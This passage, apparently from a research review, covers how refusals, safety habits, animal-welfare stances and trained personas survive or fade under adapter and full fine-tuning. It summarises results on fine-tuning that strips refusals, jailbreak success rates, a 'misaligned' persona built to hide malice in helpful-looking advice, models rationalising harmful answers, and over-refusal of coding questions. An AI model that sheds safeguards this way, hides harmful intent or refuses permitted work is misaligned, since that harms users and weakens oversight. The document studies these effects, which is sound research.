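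These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of low-rank adapters. Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's MMLU score by 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 the model scored little better than guessing. This suggests the training was far too aggressive, and a gentler version might have preserved more refusals. Guo and colleagues also didn't match the methods by how much the models learned. By Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb, their learning rate for LoRA was low relative to the one for full fine-tuning, so the LoRA models may have kept their refusals partly because they had learned less.

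Extra refusal training before fine-tuning gave unreliable protection. Guo and colleagues trained two more versions of the Llama parent, one on 256 refusals and the other on about 10,000, until neither gave any harmful answers. After low-rank fine-tuning on the 5,000 harmless examples, the ordinary parent gave harmful answers to 44.8% of requests. The version trained on 256 refusals did worse, at 58.8%, and the version trained on about 10,000 did better, at 31.2%. A perfect safety score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how many refusals will persist.

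An earlier study, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite ranking of the two methods in LLaVA, a family of models built by training a chat model to handle images. The researchers gave the original chat model and its descendants the same text-only requests and counted any answer without a set refusal phrase as a failure. On one set of unsafe requests, the 7-billion-parameter chat model failed 9.5% of the time, its fully fine-tuned descendant 26.5%, and its low-rank descendant 31.0%. The low-rank versions did worse than the fully fine-tuned ones on every test of unsafe requests, at both model sizes.

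An automatic filter flagged 247 training examples as harmful, including insults to religions and jailbreak prompts. After Zong and colleagues removed these examples and retrained the models, the failure rates were 22.5% for full fine-tuning and 21.5% for LoRA. They argue that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, so it picked up more from the harmful ones. That is plausible, although at the larger model size LoRA still did worse than full fine-tuning on one test and better on another.

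The two studies are broadly consistent. Adapters seem to protect refusals when the data are clean and the training is short, but the advantage shrinks as training continues, and a little harmful data can reverse it. Even with the harmful examples removed, failure rates stayed well above the parent model's in most tests, so those examples caused only part of the increase.

### Adapters that add refusals

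Training a model to reason through hard problems often weakens its refusals. Developers can restore them with further training, but this tends to make the model worse at reasoning, an effect known as the "safety tax". In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tried to avoid this effect with low-rank adapters. They trained three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either an adapter or full fine-tuning. They then tested the models' safety on two sets of harmful questions, and their reasoning on math, science and code.

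Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning made the models about equally safe, but the adapters largely preserved reasoning while full fine-tuning reduced it. Some adapters caused a slight drop, mainly on the 14-billion-parameter model's coding tests, and others came with small gains. Rank 1 was enough for the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters on the middle third of the layers worked about as well as adapters on all of them, while adapters on early or late layers gave worse results.

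Part of the safety tax may be excessive refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer coding questions. A refusal counts as a failure on a coding test even if the model can still write the program.

Mou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ordinary chat models, with 4,000 jailbreak prompts and safe responses. The table shows the attack success rate on one jailbreak test and the score on MMLU.

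| Parent | Attack success: parent | LoRA | Full | MMLU: parent | LoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1% | 7.8% | 0.05% | 70.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3% | 0.45% | 0.05% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7% | 7.2% | 0% | 56.8% | 53.4% | 6.3% |

Full fine-tuning blocked slightly more jailbreaks but badly damaged two of the three models. Mixing in ordinary data repaired much of this damage but let more jailbreaks through. The adapters needed no ordinary data. Adapters trained with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning blocked fewer jailbreaks, reducing Qwen's attack success rate only to 29.4%.

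In a further experiment, Mou and colleagues added safety data in three rounds, as a developer might when new jailbreaks appear. The success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while the model's MMLU score dropped by less than one point. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who adapts to each update.

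The two papers explain the small loss of ability differently. Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyzed a simplified case, a linear model in which an old ability and a new behavior use separate parts of the input. If the new behavior needs rank k and the adapter has rank r, which is at least k, the error on the old ability is at most about

C(r − k) / d

where C is the error of a model that has lost the ability entirely. The number d, the ability's "intrinsic dimension", is large when the ability is spread evenly over many directions. Any rank the new behavior doesn't need goes into erasing the old ability's strongest directions, because these only add noise to the new task. With three ranks to spare, an ability with an intrinsic dimension of 100 loses at most about 3% of C, while one with a dimension of 4 could lose 75%. Full fine-tuning, in the same model, destroys the old ability completely.

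On this account, adapters should do well when refusal is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, assuming that following instructions is simpler than reasoning. As they predicted, the adapter no longer balanced safety and usefulness well. But Mou and colleagues succeeded with chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the smaller model's size may explain its failure instead.

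Mou and colleagues attribute their results to the direction of the weight updates, arguing that updates nearly perpendicular to the original weights don't interfere with existing abilities. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original weight matrix. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. However, two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a low value is unremarkable. The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting were also unlike the parent model's directions.

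The activations give a better clue. Mou and colleagues' adapters changed most of the weights more than full fine-tuning did, but their effect on the activations was more selective, with smaller changes on harmless requests and larger ones on jailbreaks.

### Do removal and addition have the same cause?

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognize harmful requests but breaks the connection between recognizing them and refusing. This would explain why refusals are easy both to lose and to restore. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a fixed apology also cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

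Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues didn't check how quickly a pretrained-only model learns to refuse, so the fast relearning is hard to interpret. A model that has already written "I'm sorry" is also likely to continue with a refusal, because refusals usually follow those words in text. In another test, they copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing. But the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token, so this test would give a similar result for nearly any change in behavior.

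Their layer-by-layer measurements are more convincing. They estimated how strongly each layer favored the opening words of a refusal and those of a compliant answer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and stayed stronger. This agrees with *DataShield*'s finding that the perception of harm survives fine-tuning.

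If so, refusals are easy both to remove and to add partly because the model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and can already both refuse and comply. Training only has to change which response it gives.

A uniform push toward compliance is enough to remove refusals, because the model already complies with harmless requests. But pushing uniformly toward refusal makes the model refuse harmless requests too, such as questions about yoga. To add refusals without this side effect, an adapter has to act mainly on harmful requests. Even a rank-1 adapter could do this in principle, if its row responds to signs of harm and its column pushes toward refusal. The selective changes that Mou and colleagues measured are consistent with this.

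Adding and removing refusals may also involve different layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got the best results from adapters in the middle layers, whereas Guo and colleagues traced the loss of refusals mainly to the last layers. But Guo and colleagues studied full fine-tuning in that experiment, so the difference could come from the training method. A direct test would compare two adapters on the same model, one that removes refusals and one that adds them.

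Models may learn to refuse before assistant training. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that pretrained-only models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. Some of the refusals that remain after low-rank fine-tuning may come from pretraining. None of the fine-tuning experiments here measured that baseline, so we can't use their results to calculate how much of the disposition persists.

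## Experiments that train one disposition on top of another

Researchers can measure persistence directly by training one disposition into a model, training a second on top of it, and testing the model at each step. Plaut (2026) did this with low-rank adapters in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* and found that most of the first disposition remained.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

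Plaut studied agents, models that act through tools such as email or a file system. The agents attempted tasks from ToolEmu, a 144-task benchmark in which a second language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. One asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. A safe agent would ask for the dose, but Qwen 2.5 7B guessed one and overwrote an existing order. An AI judge scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

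The four parent models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Their developers had already given them safety training, but they scored poorly on safety from the start, as did the 15 other open-weight models in the study. They usually acted at the first opportunity rather than gathering information. Plaut had expected the parent models to start out safe and become less so after helpfulness training. The developers' safety training had evidently not carried over to agent tasks, so Plaut had to train the models to be safe before testing whether safety would last.

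Both stages used DPO, with adapters of rank 16 or 64. The training pairs came from 27 models' attempts at the tasks. Each pair had two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least two points, on safety in the first stage and on helpfulness in the second. After the first stage, Plaut merged the adapter into the parent and trained a new adapter on the result. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing, and the finished models were always scored by a different judge from the one that scored their training data.

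Plaut defines the persistence of safety training as

Persistence = [Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

where S is a model trained only on safety, H is one trained only on helpfulness, and S,H is one trained on safety and then helpfulness. To take invented scores, suppose H scores 1.0 for safety, S scores 2.5, and S,H scores 2.2. Safety training was then worth 1.5 points, of which 1.2 remain, so persistence is 80%. The baseline here is the helpfulness-only model rather than a pretrained-only one. A result of 0% would mean that helpfulness training had completely undone the safety training.

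At rank 16, an average of 84% of the safety gain persisted through later helpfulness training at both values of β, the DPO setting that limits how far a model drifts. At rank 64, the averages were 80% and 92%. In the reverse order, only 11% and 4% of the helpfulness gain persisted through later safety training at rank 16. The table shows the average scores at rank 16 with the weaker limit on drift.

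| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Helpfulness training alone did not make the parent models more helpful, so there was no real gain for the later safety training to erase. The safety training mostly reduced the parents' existing readiness to act. In that sense, a low-rank adapter largely overrode a disposition that all four parents shared.

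The helpfulness training also had little effect when there was more room for improvement. Safety training had left the models 0.73 points less helpful than the helpfulness-only models, and the second stage recovered only 0.14 points. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but could not rule it out. If it was ineffective, the 84% figure overstates how well safety would survive a stronger second stage. DPO's limit on drift can't be the whole explanation, because the first stage had the same limit and changed the models much more.

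The result also depends on the judge. In the same set of runs, the models that Qwen 3 32B judged kept all of their safety gain, while those that GPT-5 mini judged kept about 72%. Each group had trained on the other judge's scores, so the training data may account for some of the difference.

Across all the training runs, models that became safer became less helpful, even when Plaut trained for both goals at once. Some of the attempts in the training data, such as those by GPT-5.1, were both safe and helpful, so this tradeoff wasn't inevitable. But the dataset for training both goals was much smaller than the others.

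### Why safety persisted here

Plaut's result is compatible with the finding that adapters can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. Those adapters were trained on data chosen to remove refusals, whereas Plaut's second stage contained nothing adversarial. Plaut's measure of safety also covered more than refusal. For example, in one ToolEmu task, the agent is asked to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be among the least safe responses.

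Both stages also used the same tasks, tools and collection of attempts, all from ToolEmu, whereas a model that goes from safety training to arithmetic moves to a different kind of text. Plaut's test tasks were new but had the same format, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether safety would persist out-of-domain.

The two goals may also overlap. For example, looking up a patient's records before changing a dose is both safer and more likely to get the task right. Plaut suggests that safety training may produce a model already close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so the second stage would have little to change. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data, so the more helpful attempt in a pair was not reliably the less safe one.

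This last point may matter most, because DPO learns from the differences between two answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how such differences affect a model's values by tracking its stances on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout post-training. They fully fine-tuned four pretrained-only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o classify answers to 550 questions as supportive, neutral or opposed.

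Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances early. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on Alpaca, whose examples lean toward supportive answers. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

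Preference optimization on two standard datasets then usually changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They think most shifts were small because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style rather than stance. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, an older method based on reinforcement learning, still had almost no effect, probably because it penalizes departures from the earlier model more effectively than DPO does.

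So an earlier value may persist because little in the later training data trains against it. This would fit Plaut's result, since the helpfulness pairs did not consistently favor unsafe behavior. DPO is still not safe in general, as the jailbreak results of Vennemeyer and colleagues showed.

### Elasticity, resistance and rebound

According to Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, it is pretraining that persists, at the expense of whatever developers add later. They call this tendency elasticity. Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity that has to compress a huge dataset and a small one does best by favoring the huge one. When a little new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion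 to that dataset's size:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, ΔD_KL is how much further the model's output moves from that dataset, and F is the same for every dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both but the stiffer one stretches less. If a pretraining corpus were 10,000 times larger than a safety dataset, a small disturbance would damage the model's fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the corpus.

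The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence, and the most recent data may have more influence than their size suggests. It also assumes that each dataset follows a particular statistical distribution.

Elasticity leads to two predictions: pretrained models tend to keep their original behavior (resistance), and the further post-training has moved a model, the faster it returns when later training pushes the opposite way (rebound).

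To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy of each after every third of the training. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward alignment) and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers (inverse alignment). Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229.

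A lower loss means that the model predicted its training text better, not necessarily that something was pulling it back toward its earlier state. The two directions used different texts, and if the earlier copy's answers were more predictable, any model would have a lower loss on them. The later copy had also passed through the earlier copy's state during its own training. The experiment didn't measure how many steps it took to reverse a behavior, which would be a more direct test.

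The rebound experiments measured behavior. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, the second stage trained directly for the opposite behavior, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from a tendency to return to pretrained behavior and how much came from the new data.

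Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separated the two by also using a second stage unrelated to safety. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force on a trained behavior is

−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

where p is the probability that the model's answer shows the behavior. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in answers that show it, and the bᵢ are the same for answers that don't. A negative total pushes the model away from the behavior. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time. If its refusals always start with the same token, the first term is −0.9, but if they start with any of ten equally likely tokens, it is only −0.09. The theory therefore predicts that a habit learned from repetitive data is easier to lose.

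The experiments agreed with this prediction. Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned models that had only been pretrained on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage of training used ordinary instruction data. Models trained to misbehave also rebounded, returning to normal after a few steps on harmless data.

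Training can leave a trace even after it is reversed. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores were close to the starting level, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned, even though they started the third stage with similar scores. The same was true of models trained to misbehave or to write positive or negative film reviews. This is good evidence that a disposition can disappear from a model's behavior and still be easy to restore. A pull toward the pretrained state alone would not explain why longer initial training made relearning faster. But the researchers used only supervised full fine-tuning, so a low-rank adapter might leave a different trace.

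Elasticity may also depend on the individual training examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. They chose examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example would change the model's weights. The attack success rate for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% after training on random examples, and to 5.8% after training on examples with gradients near the median.

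Training on the large-gradient examples also left the model's output closer to that of its pretrained-only version, as elasticity would predict. The evidence that these examples push the weights back toward pretraining is weaker. In the final layer of the Qwen model, the gradients' similarity to the direction of reversal was 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for moderate ones, and the middle layers showed no difference. Many of the large-gradient examples called for very short answers, which differ sharply from a chat model's usual style. Bach and colleagues may therefore have found examples that disrupt the assistant's format and remove some of its refusals as a side effect.

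### A stance on animal welfare

Concern for animals is a useful test of persistence because ordinary post-training data rarely address it. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, used a rank-16 adapter to train Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic documents that encouraged compassion for animals. They then trained the model with another rank-16 adapter on 5,000 examples of either coding or general helpfulness, the latter from Dolly. An AI judge scored the models' answers on ANIMA, a benchmark of moral reasoning about animals.

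| Second stage | ANIMA, English | ANIMA, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% |

Helpfulness training reduced the compassion scores substantially, while coding training did not. Scores also fell in other languages, even though all the second-stage examples were in English. The helpfulness-trained model's answer to a question about wild horses overrunning a farm covered culling, fencing and permits but not the horses' welfare.

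Some of this drop may be a loss of general ability rather than compassion. After helpfulness training, the score on ANIMA's control questions, which test whether a model wrongly extends moral concern to things that can't feel, fell from 56% to 22%. Dolly also contains many errors and poorly written answers. Seawell and colleagues found the same ranking when they used reinforcement learning and a different helpfulness dataset. The model trained on helpfulness scored 15.4%, and the one trained on coding scored 30.3%. However, the two runs used different reward models, so the subject of the training data was not the only difference.

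These scores don't show how much of the compassion survived, because the comparison lacks a model that had the helpfulness training but not the compassion training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), an earlier study, provides a rough baseline. Its pretrained model scored 10.2% on an older version of ANIMA before ordinary instruction training and between 17% and 20% after it. If the two versions of ANIMA are comparable, some of the compassion probably survived the helpfulness training.

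Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tested whether the form of the first training affects how long its effect lasts. They trained one model on documents about compassion and another on compassionate answers to questions, both with low-rank adapters. The document-trained model scored 76.8% and the answer-trained model 40.4%. After 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were nearly equal, at 52.2% and 51.7%.

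The second model's score rose by 11 points during this unrelated training, so ANIMA apparently measures more than compassion. The first model had also trained on about 27 times as many tokens about compassion, which makes its large early lead less surprising. Other researchers have found that values a model learns from documents can survive later fine-tuning when it trains on the documents before any assistant training.

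A stance can also come from pretraining. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) gave two pretrained-only models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, 50 choices between a completion that favored animal welfare and one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. Both models preferred the completion that favored animal welfare in 48 cases. They then trained rank-32 adapters on sets of 100 short passages about animals. The sets differed in style, such as whether the writing was emotional or neutral.

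The preference score is how much higher a model's average log-probability per token is for the pro-animal completion than for the alternative. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the score started at 0.77, and most adapters lowered it. Training on passages with emotional language reduced it to 0.66, and training on matching passages without emotional language reduced it to 0.49. Only a few training sets, such as those with explicit moral vocabulary, clearly raised it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which started at 0.59, most adapters left the score unchanged or slightly higher.

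A small adapter can therefore weaken a stance from pretraining even when the adapter's training text is about the same subject and often sympathetic. The larger model was more stable, which fits the idea that small datasets do little to change what a model learned in pretraining, and Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 passages may be barely enough to move a model of that size. But the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so size may not be the reason.

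## Experiments that give a model a new persona

A persona is a consistent pattern of traits and values across many tasks, unlike a single tendency such as refusing harmful requests or caring about animals. Training a new persona therefore tests how much of an assistant's character an adapter can replace at once. AI companies already train personas, but they don't disclose the full details of their methods. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic added "character training" with Claude 3 to give the model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

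### How Open Character Training works

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version of character training. They trained 11 personas into each of three assistant models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Eight were mainly conversational styles, such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful. The other three involved values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's well-being first, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

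For each persona, the researchers first wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous assistant, for example, teases people gently and jokes about its own imperfections.

The next step was distillation, which means training a model on a teacher model's answers. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treated the teacher's answers as preferred and the model's own as rejected, which directly trained the model away from its parent's usual manner. This may be why it worked so well, since Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO shifts a model's stances most when the paired answers take opposite sides.

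In the last stage, introspection, each model wrote 10,000 replies to ten prompts about itself and held 2,000 conversations with itself. When asked for a Wikipedia-style biography, a nonchalant Llama model explained that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on these 12,000 texts, so that it would learn details of the character that the constitution left out. Both training stages used rank-64 adapters, which the researchers merged into one adapter for release. (Developers can also scale and combine adapters for different traits.)

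### What the new persona replaced

Models' descriptions of their own character are unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues tested which traits models choose to express. They gave the model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one in its answer without revealing which. A judge model then guessed the chosen trait from the answer. From 25,000 answers per model, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how strongly each model favored them.

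Before fine-tuning, Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. Their trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Fine-tuning all three on the loving persona raised the correlation to 0.87, so the adapters evidently overrode much of what distinguished the parent models.

However, that figure covers only the loving persona. GLM 4.5 Air was also both the teacher and the judge, so the test may partly measure how well the models learned GLM's version of that persona.

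Maiya and colleagues also tried to bring back the original assistant by adding instructions to each prompt, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. They then used a classifier to identify the persona from the answer. When the persona came only from a system prompt, models often reverted to a generic assistant. Adding a persona direction to the activations preserved the persona better than a system prompt in Llama and Gemma, but worked poorly in Qwen. Trained personas persisted best on average.

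In a separate test, the parent wrote the first answer in a conversation, the user said "Tell me more", and the adapted model replied. The table shows the classifier's F1 score for recognizing the intended persona in that reply. F1 combines the share of cases the classifier found with the share of its guesses that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1, distillation only | F1, distillation and introspection |
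|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After distillation alone, a single answer from the parent model was often enough to bring back the parent's manner. Adding introspection made this much less common. Lambert (2025) reports in *Opening the black box of character training* that Qwen's built-in persona is harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's, and Qwen did score lowest here.

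### What remained of the parent

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training changes a model's manner more than the content of its answers. They show answers from five personas to a user who asked where to buy steroids, and all five are refusals. The original Llama model answered, "I can't help with that." The caring version gently suggested healthier approaches. The sarcastic version joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, then recommended legal supplements. But this is only one question, and the five personas don't include the misaligned one.

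Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, measured refusals more thoroughly. They used rank-32 adapters to train gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on constitutions with five rules. Three rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences the parent lacked, for America and for six cheeses. After training, the models almost always chose American companies and the listed cheeses, which the parent rarely did. Neither the parent nor the trained models gave any harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests. Since the constitutions prohibited helping with serious harm, this doesn't show whether refusals would survive training on a constitution without a rule about harm.

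There is also evidence that a change of manner can affect values. *Side Effects of Character Training* compares Maiya and colleagues' 11 Qwen adapters on all 11 constitutions. Language models judged one another's answers to moral dilemmas, and each model received a score of

Elo = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(Nt)

where N is the number of models and t is the share of the judges' trust that the model earned. A gain of 120 points means about twice as much trust.

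On average, an adapter raised the model's score on the adapter's own constitution by 156 points. The adapter for "goodness", which corresponds to the flourishing persona, gained only 15 points on its constitution, and every other adapter, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score. The paper's explanation is that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, so almost any change made it worse. The sarcasm adapter raised the misalignment score by 140 points, more than the misalignment adapter did (115).

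The same constitutions reduced goodness less when used as system prompts than when trained into adapters. Qwen often refused when prompted to be misaligned, which raised its goodness score. An adapter can therefore weaken values that hold up against a prompt. The size of the effect is less certain, because the judges were language models and may have mistaken sarcasm about a moral dilemma for malice.

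Maiya and colleagues report that character training doesn't reduce general ability, except with the misaligned persona. Their benchmark scores, in percent, only partly support this:

| Parent | Persona | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 45.9 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| | Flourishing | 42.9 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| | Loving | 45.4 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| | Misaligned | 34.1 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
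| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 54.7 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| | Flourishing | 47.9 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| | Loving | 47.4 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| | Misaligned | 35.6 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

Llama's small drops on MMLU could be chance, since the standard error is over three points. Qwen's drops of about seven points on TruthfulQA are too large to be chance. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, so the drops may reflect a change in disposition rather than lost knowledge. The flourishing persona did no better than the loving one, even though its constitution calls for telling hard truths.

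The misaligned persona's results are harder to interpret because its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. A low score could mean that the model had lost knowledge or was withholding it.

### New topics and new settings

A trained persona can carry over almost completely to new topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five assistant models to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions, then tested them on finance, security and sports. They compared how often the persona appeared on the training topic (p_in) and on a new one (p_out), and found that

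Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of topics. If α is 0 and β is 1, the two rates are equal. If α is still 0 but β is 0.5, a rate of 84% on the training topic predicts 69% on the new one.

For sycophancy, the rates were nearly equal. The formula also predicted the behavior of models the researchers hadn't used to fit it. An unsafe persona, the kind that narrow harmful data can produce, spread less completely. Neither the adapter's rank nor the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning changed its β much, so a low rank doesn't confine a persona to its training topic.

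Moving from chat to other kinds of work seems to weaken personas more. In May 2026, other researchers tested Maiya and colleagues' released adapters in agents. They gave each model a long system prompt, a set of tools and a task that ended with an email, then ran the persona classifier on the email. Across ten personas, the classifier's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.94 in chat, depending on the model, but 0.29 to 0.55 in the emails. Random guessing would score about 0.09, so part of the persona survived. Adapters from the distillation stage alone scored 0.18 to 0.26.

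One objection is that a model may suit its tone to the occasion, just as a sarcastic person can write a plain business email without any change of character. The classifier was also trained on chat answers, so it might miss a persona that shows differently in an email. Having the same models write the same emails in an ordinary chat would help separate the effect of the email format from the effect of the agent setting.

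The researchers took the close match between their chat scores and Maiya and colleagues' F1 scores as a sign that their setup was sound. The match is weaker support than it appears, because Maiya and colleagues scored replies that followed an answer from the parent, while the follow-up scored first answers. The drop in the emails doesn't depend on this comparison.

The setting also strongly affects personas that come from prompts. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) describes 1,890 sessions in which three models played three games with ten assigned personas. The story around the task explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in behavior than the persona did. Trained personas may be more robust, but the finding makes it plausible that a system prompt full of tools would weaken a persona's effect.

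To explain why some trained behaviors spread to new contexts, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, which influences its behavior in every context, and local personas for particular system prompts. On this account, a trained behavior should spread widely if training changes the default persona and stay local if training uses an unusual system prompt.

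Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on behaviors such as mentioning goblins, training each model under one of 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The further the prompt moved them, the more the new behavior was confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

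Even after fine-tuning changes a model's default behavior, a different context can partly reverse the change. Qwen3-4B accepted all harmful requests after being trained to do so without a system prompt. With a system prompt that told it to refuse, it accepted 26.2%, compared with 0% for the parent. The email result looks similar, in that character training mostly changed the default, and the new persona weakened but did not disappear under a very different prompt.

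### Training against the new persona

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether their constitutions would withstand reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking them. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized harmful answers to the plain versions. On new math-style requests, the parent model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with constitutions reached 60% in the same number of steps and had roughly caught up with the parent after 120.

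Training on the constitution therefore slowed the change but didn't prevent it. Training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much, so the delay may have come from the extra training rather than from the rule.

The rules still influenced the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The parent did this before 34% of its harmful answers. A trained value can therefore remain in a model's reasoning without controlling its behavior. The preference for America often weakened during this training, even though the rewards had no obvious connection to it.

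### A failure on small models

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to give small models the habits of checking their work, admitting uncertainty and responding to correction. Sadasivan trained an adapter for Qwen3-0.6B on 1,085 examples that three teacher models had produced in four stages. The training initially appeared to raise the model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 14.6% to 29.9%, and its score for recognizing uncertainty by 33.9 points.

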